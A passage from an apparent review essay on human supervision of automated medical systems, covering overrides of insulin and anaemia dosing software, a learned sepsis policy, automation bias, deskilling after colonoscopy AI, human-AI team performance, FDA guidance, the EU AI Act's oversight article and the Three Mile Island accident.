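A study that switched the software off and then on again makes that last explanation less likely. In *The anaemia control model*, Bucalo, Barbieri and colleagues (2018) followed a little over 200 patients for 18 months, through one period with the software, one without it and another with it. Haemoglobin was in range 72.7% of the time without the software and 80.9% after it returned. A steady improvement in the clinics' care could also have produced that rise, but it would not so easily explain why patients received less darbepoetin in the first period with the software than in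 the period without it.

How much the software helped depended on the clinics used for comparison. In *The Use of Anemia Control Model*, Garbelli, Bellocchio and colleagues compared patients whose doctors followed the software's suggestions with similar patients in clinics without it. They sorted those clinics by how often each had reached the haemoglobin target before.

| Clinics without the software | Reaching the target, with software relative to without | Inappropriate use of the drug | Severe anaemia |
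|---|---|---|---|
| On target less than 70% of the time | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| On target 70–80% of the time | 1.08 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| On target more than 80% of the time | 1.01 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Compared with the best clinics, the software had only a 1% advantage in reaching the target, although inappropriate use of the drug was still a third lower with it. Even that 1% may be an overestimate, because the software's group includes only cases in which a doctor agreed with it, while the clinics' results also include cases in which a doctor would have disagreed with the software.

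Whether patients benefit is less clear. *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of the software's suggestions with matched patients in clinics without the software. The first group had 74 hospital admissions per 100 patient-years and the second had 87. Death rates did not clearly differ. About 75% of the first group received haemodiafiltration, a more intensive form of dialysis, compared with about 20% of the second, and the analysis could not adjust for this. Fresenius employs the researchers and runs the clinics in the study.

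### Nurses who gave less insulin than the computer advised

Intensive care nurses rarely override computerized insulin protocols, and when they do, they mostly give less insulin. *Glucose control in intensive care* describes a program that made 3,285 dose recommendations in Graz and Zurich. Nurses overruled 59 of them (1.8%), lowering the dose 54 times and raising it 5 times. Some changes were trivial, such as giving no insulin instead of 0.6 units an hour, while others were large, such as giving 5 units an hour instead of 15. Nurses mainly overruled the program because the recommended change seemed very small or very large, or because they felt uneasy about the rate.

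Overrides were about equally rare in Graz and Zurich, although the nurses had very different opinions of the program. Among those who answered a questionnaire, 31 of 33 in Graz rated its efficacy favourably, but only 2 of 18 in Zurich did. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that staff trust a device.

In a small pilot in Liège, nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations (12%), according to *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*. In 15 of these overrides they chose a lower insulin rate, and in several they also shortened the time to the next measurement. One nurse gave 3 units an hour for two hours when the protocol recommended 6 units an hour for three. Giving less and measuring sooner is a sensible way to act on a doubt, because the nurse soon learns whether the patient needs more.

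The largest count of overrides comes from a trial of another program, LOGIC-Insulin, in 777 patients. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* reports 240 minor and 147 major overrides, together fewer than 2 for every 100 glucose measurements. It classes only 14 of the major overrides as justified, and only 2 of those were meant to prevent low glucose. That is a poor record, though a few justified overrides can outweigh many needless ones if they prevent enough harm.

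Glucose readings after a nurse overrides an insulin-dosing program can sometimes show which dose was better, because more insulin can only lower glucose. For example, the program might recommend 15 units an hour and the nurse might give 5. If glucose still falls to 75 mg/dL, the recommended dose would almost certainly have caused a dangerous low. If glucose stays at 220, the nurse probably gave too little. Results in between are harder to interpret, but the clear cases can be judged without a comparison group, so it matters less that nurses override in difficult cases.

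### Pump users who stopped giving mealtime doses

Some pump users have stopped giving themselves mealtime doses outside of any trial. Tandem searched the records of 291,769 Control-IQ users for periods of at least a week in which the user gave no dose. Polin's *What Happens When People Don't Bolus for Extended Periods of Time* reports that 28,790 people, or about one in ten, had at least one such period, and 102 had gone six months or more. Their glucose was in range for a median of 62% of the time on days without user doses and 57 to 60% on days with them. Time with low glucose was under 0.6% in both cases.

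Control was slightly worse on days with user doses, but these figures can't show whether the doses helped or hurt, because users chose which days to dose. Polin suggests that people give extra insulin when their glucose is already high, so bad days lead to doses rather than the reverse. People may also stop dosing when they eat little because of illness or a low-carbohydrate diet. And a day counts as one with user doses even if the user gave a single dose long after the meal, which is very different from announcing every meal on time.

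These users were also atypical. On days when they dosed, their time in range was about 10 points below that of the Control-IQ users in the six-month trial of pump settings, so skipping doses probably lowered it less than it would for a careful user. In randomized comparisons, where users did not choose when to stop, announcing meals improved glucose control somewhat or made no detectable difference. According to the records, many people already use a hybrid system without its mealtime input, apparently without more low glucose. Tandem funded the analysis and employs Polin.

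### A sepsis policy learned from hospital records

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with fluid and vasopressors but disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues looked for a better policy in the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions at one American hospital.

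They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a program used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to place the patient in one of 750 groups, or states. It also sorted the treatment into one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. It then calculated the long-run value $Q$ of giving dose $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\,r(s') + 0.99\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

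Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is how often patients in state $s$ who received dose $a$ moved to state $s'$. The reward $r$ is 100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies and 0 until then. In each state, the policy recommends the dose with the highest value. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on about 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy recommended, and it rose as doses went further above or below those.

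That pattern is much weaker evidence than it looks. Mildly ill patients need little treatment, so the policy and the doctor both choose low doses and the gap between them is small. A large gap can occur only when one of them chooses a high dose, which happens mostly with very sick patients. Mortality will then rise with the gap even if the policy is useless. For example, if a policy never gives vasopressors, its gap from the doctor's dose is the dose the patient received. Doctors give more to sicker patients, so mortality is lowest where the doctor also gave none. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues made this criticism of sepsis policies in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), and showed that random doses and no treatment could produce similar curves of mortality against the gap.

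Komorowski and colleagues also used a better method, importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose whole course of treatment resembled the policy's. This avoids judging the policy by doses it would not have given, but few patients were treated that similarly. If a doctor's choice matches the policy's at 60% of steps, the chance of matching at all 18 steps of a three-day stay is $0.6^{18}$, or about 1 in 10,000. Out of 17,000 patients, fewer than two would match throughout. Researchers can give partial matches some weight, but the estimate may still depend on a few patients.

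No calculation can recover information that is missing from the records. If two patients' records show the same condition and the doctor gives more vasopressor to the one who looks worse, the program will wrongly attribute the sicker patients' deaths to the drug. Petch and colleagues argue that warfarin dosing is an easier problem than sepsis treatment because their records contained the data that doctors routinely use and every INR reading provided feedback, whereas in sepsis the only feedback is whether the patient survives after many decisions.

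A later randomized trial found no clear benefit from a general shift towards the doses the policy recommended. CLOVERS (2023) assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure either to restricted fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more generous fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial applied the same strategy to everyone in a group, whereas the learned policy varies doses with the patient's state, so the result doesn't show that the policy is wrong.

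Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor in septic shock, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals, then tested it on more than 10,000 patients elsewhere in the United States. Under the rule, 87% of the test patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did. They would also have started it while on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctor's decision matched the rule.

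One decision about when to start a drug is easier to evaluate than 18 choices among 25 doses, and a consistent result in several sets of hospitals is less likely to come from a quirk of one database. But doctors may have held vasopressin back for reasons that no hospital recorded, and testing in more hospitals doesn't remove a bias that they all share. An older randomized trial, VASST (2008), gave 778 patients who were already on norepinephrine either vasopressin or more norepinephrine. Within 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died. The odds of death were about 15% lower with vasopressin, close to the 19% reduction in the records, but the trial was too small to rule out chance and did not test the learned rule. The records are a good reason to run a trial that randomizes patients to the rule or to usual care, which could settle the question.

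### Testing whether doctors know something the algorithm does not

Records can also help determine whether the person's decisions contain any information that the algorithm lacks, which is a more modest question than whether an override helped. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The test does not require the person to be more accurate than the algorithm, since the theory of overlapping information implies that a less accurate judge can still add information.

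Let $X$ be the data that the algorithm can use, $\hat{Y}$ the person's prediction and $Y$ what actually happened. If the person knows nothing useful beyond $X$, then among patients with the same $X$ the prediction should be unrelated to the outcome:

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

To test this, Alur and colleagues first find pairs of patients whose data are identical, or as close as possible, and count the errors in the person's predictions. For each pair, they toss a coin and swap the two predictions if it comes up heads. They count the errors again, and repeat this shuffle a thousand times. If the person was using only $X$, the real predictions should do no better than the shuffled ones. If hardly any of the shuffles produce as few errors as the real predictions, the person was probably telling apart patients who look the same in the data.

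They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

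| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that proved correct | Bad outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes | Others correctly sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The cutoff of 7 classifies the most patients correctly, but it would send home more than a quarter of those who went on to have a bad outcome. The cutoff of 1 is a stronger alternative to the doctors' judgment. It would miss slightly more bad outcomes than the doctors did but avoid many more unnecessary admissions.

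Even so, the doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine items, swapping the decisions within a pair usually didn't change how many were correct, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. The swap mattered in 44 pairs. In 42 of them, the doctor had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent the other home, while in 2 the doctor had done the reverse. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. Doctors can ask patients about things the score leaves out, such as whether they take blood thinners.

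The test can detect whether doctors have useful information beyond the score's nine items, but it doesn't measure how well they use it. The result therefore doesn't justify overruling the score whenever doctors disagree with it. Here, the extra information changed the result in fewer than 5% of pairs. If that information was mainly about who took blood thinners, adding blood thinner use to the score as a tenth item might remove the doctors' advantage.

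Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test also assumes the decision does not change the outcome. Admission could change it if a specialist operates on a bleed that would have stopped at home. They think this matters little in their data, because a different doctor decides on the procedure and the records show when discharged patients return. The limitation is more serious for closed-loop devices, because a dose of insulin is meant to change the outcome. If two wearers have identical readings and the one who takes extra insulin does better, this could mean either that the wearer knew something the readings didn't show or that the extra insulin would have helped both.

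In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) extended the test from predictions to actions, using records of university advisers who helped students with help from an algorithm. They prove that records alone cannot establish that an expert aimed an action at the right person. For insulin, researchers could partly get around this limit by asking wearers to predict their glucose two hours ahead without acting on the prediction. The original test would then apply, because a prediction that nobody acts on can't change the glucose.

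### How to randomize overrides

A randomized test would separate the effect of overriding from the difficulty of the cases in which people override. When the operator asks for a different dose, the device would record both the operator's dose and the algorithm's, and choose at random which one to give. Both groups would consist of moments when somebody wanted to override, so they would be equally difficult on average, including in ways nobody recorded.

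For an insulin pump, such a trial could be fairly quick. Suppose that the outcome is time in range over the next four hours, which varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, the trial needs about

$$\frac{15.7 \times 35^2}{5^2} \approx 770$$

requests in each group. If 200 wearers each made one request every two days, they would produce enough in about two weeks. In practice it would take longer, because repeated requests from one person tell researchers less than the same number from different people.

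The device could not refuse urgent requests, because a wearer who feels faint must be able to stop the insulin at once and a nurse must be able to respond to a bleed. The trial could limit randomization to requests where the operator's dose and the algorithm's dose both fall within limits that independent doctors consider safe, and let the operator override a refusal by pressing a second button. Researchers would still compare the groups as the device assigned them, since excluding operators who overrode a refusal would bring back the confounding. The result would apply to ordinary disagreements, not to emergencies.

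People would also change their behaviour once they learned that the device sometimes ignored them. They might stop asking, or ask for twice the dose they wanted. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, discuss a similar problem in trials of algorithms that advise people, and found that only 51 of 274 such trials had dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They recommend randomizing people rather than single decisions, so that some have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, some gain it at staggered times and some lose it. The algorithm keeps recording its recommendations even when nobody can see them.

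The same design would suit overrides, with some wearers gaining or losing the override button partway through. It would show whether the button helps over months, and whether people pay less attention to their glucose without it. Randomizing individual requests would better show which overrides help, especially if the device asks for a reason before it randomizes. Researchers could then compare requests in which the wearer reports a fact, such as "I have eaten", with those in which the wearer only expresses impatience.

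## Studies of people supervising automated systems

An override button helps a patient only if someone notices when to press it. That person usually has to watch a device that works well for days or months at a time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people find this so hard. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but most of it applies equally well to a nurse monitoring an automatic ventilator.

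### What automation leaves for the person

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Both require skills that people gain and keep by controlling the process themselves. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target, much as a controller does when its gain is too high. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice. An expert who has only monitored for years may therefore control the process like a beginner, and has to take over just when it is behaving abnormally.

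The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm often has to act without that preparation.

Operators can't realistically be expected to watch more carefully. In the laboratory studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

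Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She calls this "an impossible task", which seems right for some kinds of checking but not for others. An anaesthetist can hardly tell whether a slightly higher rate of propofol would be better, but can see that the patient is moving or that the drip has come loose.

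### Missed failures

Bainbridge's argument had few measurements behind it. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about 33% of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who only had to monitor did well in both conditions, so the misses came from competing work as well as from trust. Competing work probably also limited the nurses' performance in the small oxygen trial with premature babies.

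A device can therefore become more reliable without making patients safer. If a device fails unpredictably ten times a year and a nurse catches 82% of the failures, about 1.8 a year go unnoticed. If a better version fails only three times a year, but the nurse has come to trust it and catches only 33%, 2.0 a year go unnoticed. The detection rates come from students doing a task much like a computer game, and should not be applied to hospitals. But staff do miss failures of closed-loop devices, as they did with the power failure in the COPD oxygen trial.

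### Wrong advice

People can also accept a wrong answer that they would have rejected on their own. The FDA uses the term automation bias for a tendency to believe information from automation without verifying it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they said was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions but still classified only 46% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

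Operators can also err by checking everything. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### How long it takes to take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator that prompted them to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The range matters more than the average because a designer has to allow for the slowest drivers.

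Medicine is probably harder in this respect. The driver is already in the seat and can see the road, whereas a nurse may be with another patient. On arrival, the nurse has to find out how much drug the device has given, how much of it has yet to act, and why the device stopped. The time available also varies. A premature baby's oxygen can fall dangerously within a minute, but when an insulin pump stops, the wearer has hours to respond, though a sleeping wearer has to wake up in time.

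Bainbridge concluded that a person can work out what is happening if a failure allows several minutes, but that the response has to be automatic if it allows only seconds. If engineers can't make the automatic response reliable enough and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. When the time available is somewhere in between, operators can learn a fixed response so well that they hardly need to think, but only with frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

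### Whether doctors lose skill

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested how well 16 airline pilots could fly by hand in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognizing an instrument failure. If the same is true in hospitals, a nurse may remember how to turn the oxygen dial but be slower to recognize why a patient needs more oxygen.

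The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a program once they were used to it. The program was switched on or off according to the date. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the program.

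The drop of 6 percentage points is large, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove it. But the study compared two periods rather than randomized groups, and other things changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those done with AI), so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead.

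Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors may have done no more colonoscopies in total, which weakens the workload explanation. The change in patients is a bigger problem, because those from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Two results give this some support. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found was almost the same before and after the centres introduced the detection program (1.91 and 1.92), though doctors who had become worse at spotting adenomas should have found fewer in these patients too. Even with the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the program was introduced. Neither result rules out a loss of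 skill, because the numbers are small and the program may have made up for only part of such a loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

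| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result, because the data are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% for the experienced doctors. The Norwegian measure also ignores the smallest growths, which doctors may start to miss first. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. Since the AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable help, they may also never have come to depend on it.

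Losing practice need not be harmful overall. In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the tool is unavailable or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

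### What people and AI achieve together

Even a supervisor who misses some failures may improve the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because luck may account for part of the better one's lead in each experiment, but it could hardly explain the whole gap.

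The average hides two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

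Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants asked to spot fake reviews could barely tell them from real ones, so they were usually wrong when they disagreed with the AI.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies for *AutoAnalysis*, whose October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people or AI alone. The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected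 errors, but the overall pattern matches the earlier analysis of almost entirely different studies.

Results in healthcare are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

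Some researchers think these results understate what people could do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that in most of them, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations seemed to do better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback and with worse results when they didn't. Because the reanalysis compares different studies, other differences between them may explain the pattern.

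### Radiologists and child-protection workers

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether doctors use AI advice well in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The history improved their assessments, which shows that they could use information the AI did not have, but the AI's predictions did not improve their assessments on average. The predictions made assessments better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

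The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image (the correlation neglect described in the formal models). Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

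*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a much better result from a field experiment with social workers. Teams in an American county decided each morning which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the child was to be taken into foster care within two years. The trial had 4,681 participants. Children whose scores the teams could see later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

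The workers did not simply follow the score, and they did not investigate more of the families with high scores. The algorithm used past records, which the workers could already see but had to search through. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and concluded that the score gave the teams more time to discuss the new allegation and what had changed in the family. The score helped most in complicated cases. In effect, the algorithm summarized the family's history and left the team to judge the current situation, which is close to the division of labour that *AutoAnalysis* found helpful.

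The trial is strong evidence that workers with the score did better than workers without it. Its randomization doesn't establish that they also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm could not legally decide a family's case, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate from the data how it would have done. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better.

### From diagnosis to continuous control

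Most of this evidence comes from single decisions about an image or a file. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies. Most were about interpreting diagnostic tests, fewer were about treatment decisions, and they usually measured short-term performance rather than patient outcomes. Several differences limit how well their results apply to a pump or a ventilator.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave an opinion and a person made the final decision, whereas a closed-loop device changes the treatment itself unless somebody stops it. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that researchers should evaluate these arrangements differently, because in one the person corrects the machine and in the other the machine assists the person. *AutoAnalysis* is even further from closed-loop devices because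 it excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, and many medical controllers are no more complicated than these.

Whether people can approve each decision also depends on how many there are. A child-protection team of about five people can spend several minutes on one family. The Omnipod 5 makes 288 decisions a day, and approving each one for 20 seconds would take its wearer 96 minutes a day and make sleep impossible. Approval is more practical for treatments that change less often. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, found that some intravenous fluid systems wait for a clinician to approve each dose, and that manufacturers could make them fully automatic just by removing that step. None of the ten systems they reviewed chose its own target.

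Single mistakes also matter less in control than in diagnosis. If a doctor and an AI program both miss a growth in the bowel, it may stay there for years, whereas a ventilator can correct a poor oxygen setting a minute later. A supervisor therefore gains little by checking every adjustment. The dangerous errors are those that feedback can't correct, such as a misplaced pressure sensor or too much insulin. These errors are rare, and people are bad at watching for rare failures.

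In some respects, the operator of a closed-loop device is better placed than the people in these experiments. A radiologist and an AI system mostly work from the same image, but a pump wearer knows about meals the pump cannot detect. The wearer also sees the result within hours, and this kind of feedback seems to help people learn when to trust a machine. My guess is that the poor average performance of human and AI combinations applies best to a person who second-guesses the controller's dose from the same readings, and hardly at all to one who reports a meal.

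### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA accepts that people may become less attentive and less skilled when a device takes over, and it asks manufacturers to design for this. Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance, but they must still show the FDA that their devices are safe.

A device enters fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device might keep giving a drug at a preset rate while it alerts the staff. Manufacturers should allow for the user's reaction time and training, and the fallback must not get in the way of someone taking over by hand.

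The fallback can greatly affect how long staff have to respond. In an invented example, a patient's blood pressure is 70 mmHg and becomes dangerous below 55. If the pump stops and the pressure falls by 5 mmHg a minute, staff have three minutes. If the pump continues at its last safe rate and the pressure falls by 0.5 mmHg a minute, they have thirty. A nurse who needs two minutes to arrive and four to understand the problem would be too late in the first case but have ample time in the second. However, holding the rate fixed can also be wrong, for instance if a faulty sensor has already made the pump give too much.

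To shorten those four minutes, the FDA recommends that the screen show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and the trend in vital signs. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the staff to enter what they gave by hand in the meantime. It should also warn them before it fails, for example when it has delivered the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching the target. Such a warning might have drawn attention to the bleeding pig in the blood pressure experiment.

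The guidance also recommends that users learn how the device works well enough to recognize its limits, and adds that it may help them to experience a failure, a missed alarm or their own complacency in a simulator. Bainbridge had similarly argued forty years earlier that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

Perhaps the most useful recommendation is that if the instructions tell a user to recognize an unsafe condition and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that people can do so, rather than rely on a warning in the manual.

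### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article specifically mentions automation bias. Under another article, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

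An AI system in a medical device generally counts as high-risk under the Act if the device needs an independent safety assessment before sale. The requirements for such products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind medical device makers as of December 2026. It may never cover the simplest controllers, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. A proportional controller with fixed constants might well fall outside that definition, although the person supervising it faces the same difficulties.

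Article 14 describes what a supervisor must be able to do but sets no minimum success rate. A device with a stop button and a clear screen could satisfy much of its wording even if nurses rarely noticed a fault in time. The FDA's request for test results is more demanding on this point.

### Nominal oversight and the case for a responsible person

Critics say that human oversight is often nominal. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to misleading environmental advertising, because it makes a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. The paper cites Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, who argues that oversight rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. An organization may also avoid triggering some European data-protection rights by adding a person who approves everything, because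 those rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better AI may lead to worse outcomes. The meta-analysis found that people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse than the AI alone, but those were also the cases in which they improved most on their own performance. Wilson and colleagues' objection to the word "loop" doesn't apply to closed-loop devices, where treatment changes the next measurement, but their criticism of nominal oversight does. Making one nurse responsible for six automatic pumps gives a hospital someone to blame after an accident, but it may not make accidents less likely.

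There are still good reasons to keep a person responsible for treatment. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* points out that an AI system "cannot bear responsibility". A patient needs someone who can explain the treatment, change its aim and answer for the result. Bainbridge also expected the public to reject dangerous systems with no human involvement. These reasons support having a clinician in charge of the treatment, but they don't show that the clinician can catch a sensor fault at three in the morning. A manufacturer that relies on clinicians to catch such faults should have to test whether they can.

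A test of whether operators respond to a fault in time needs to be fairly large. A manufacturer could have nurses look after simulated patients for a whole shift, with their usual interruptions, and introduce one fault without warning. If 30 nurses were tested and all responded in time, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as about 10%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer would need to test about 300 nurses and have all of them respond in time. For a fault that could kill a patient within minutes, an automatic safeguard may be safer and cheaper to test.

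## Accidents and rescues in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Some failures of supervision are too rare to appear in any manufacturer's tests. Accident investigators can study them because aircraft and nuclear plants record what the instruments showed and what the automatic systems did, and cockpit recorders also capture what the crew said. A good accident report can establish almost second by second what information the operators and the automatic systems had, but it can't establish how often people or machines fail.

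### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. As the pressure fell, emergency pumps came on automatically and injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100, and the core overheated and partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) and other investigators concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Little radioactivity escaped, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects.

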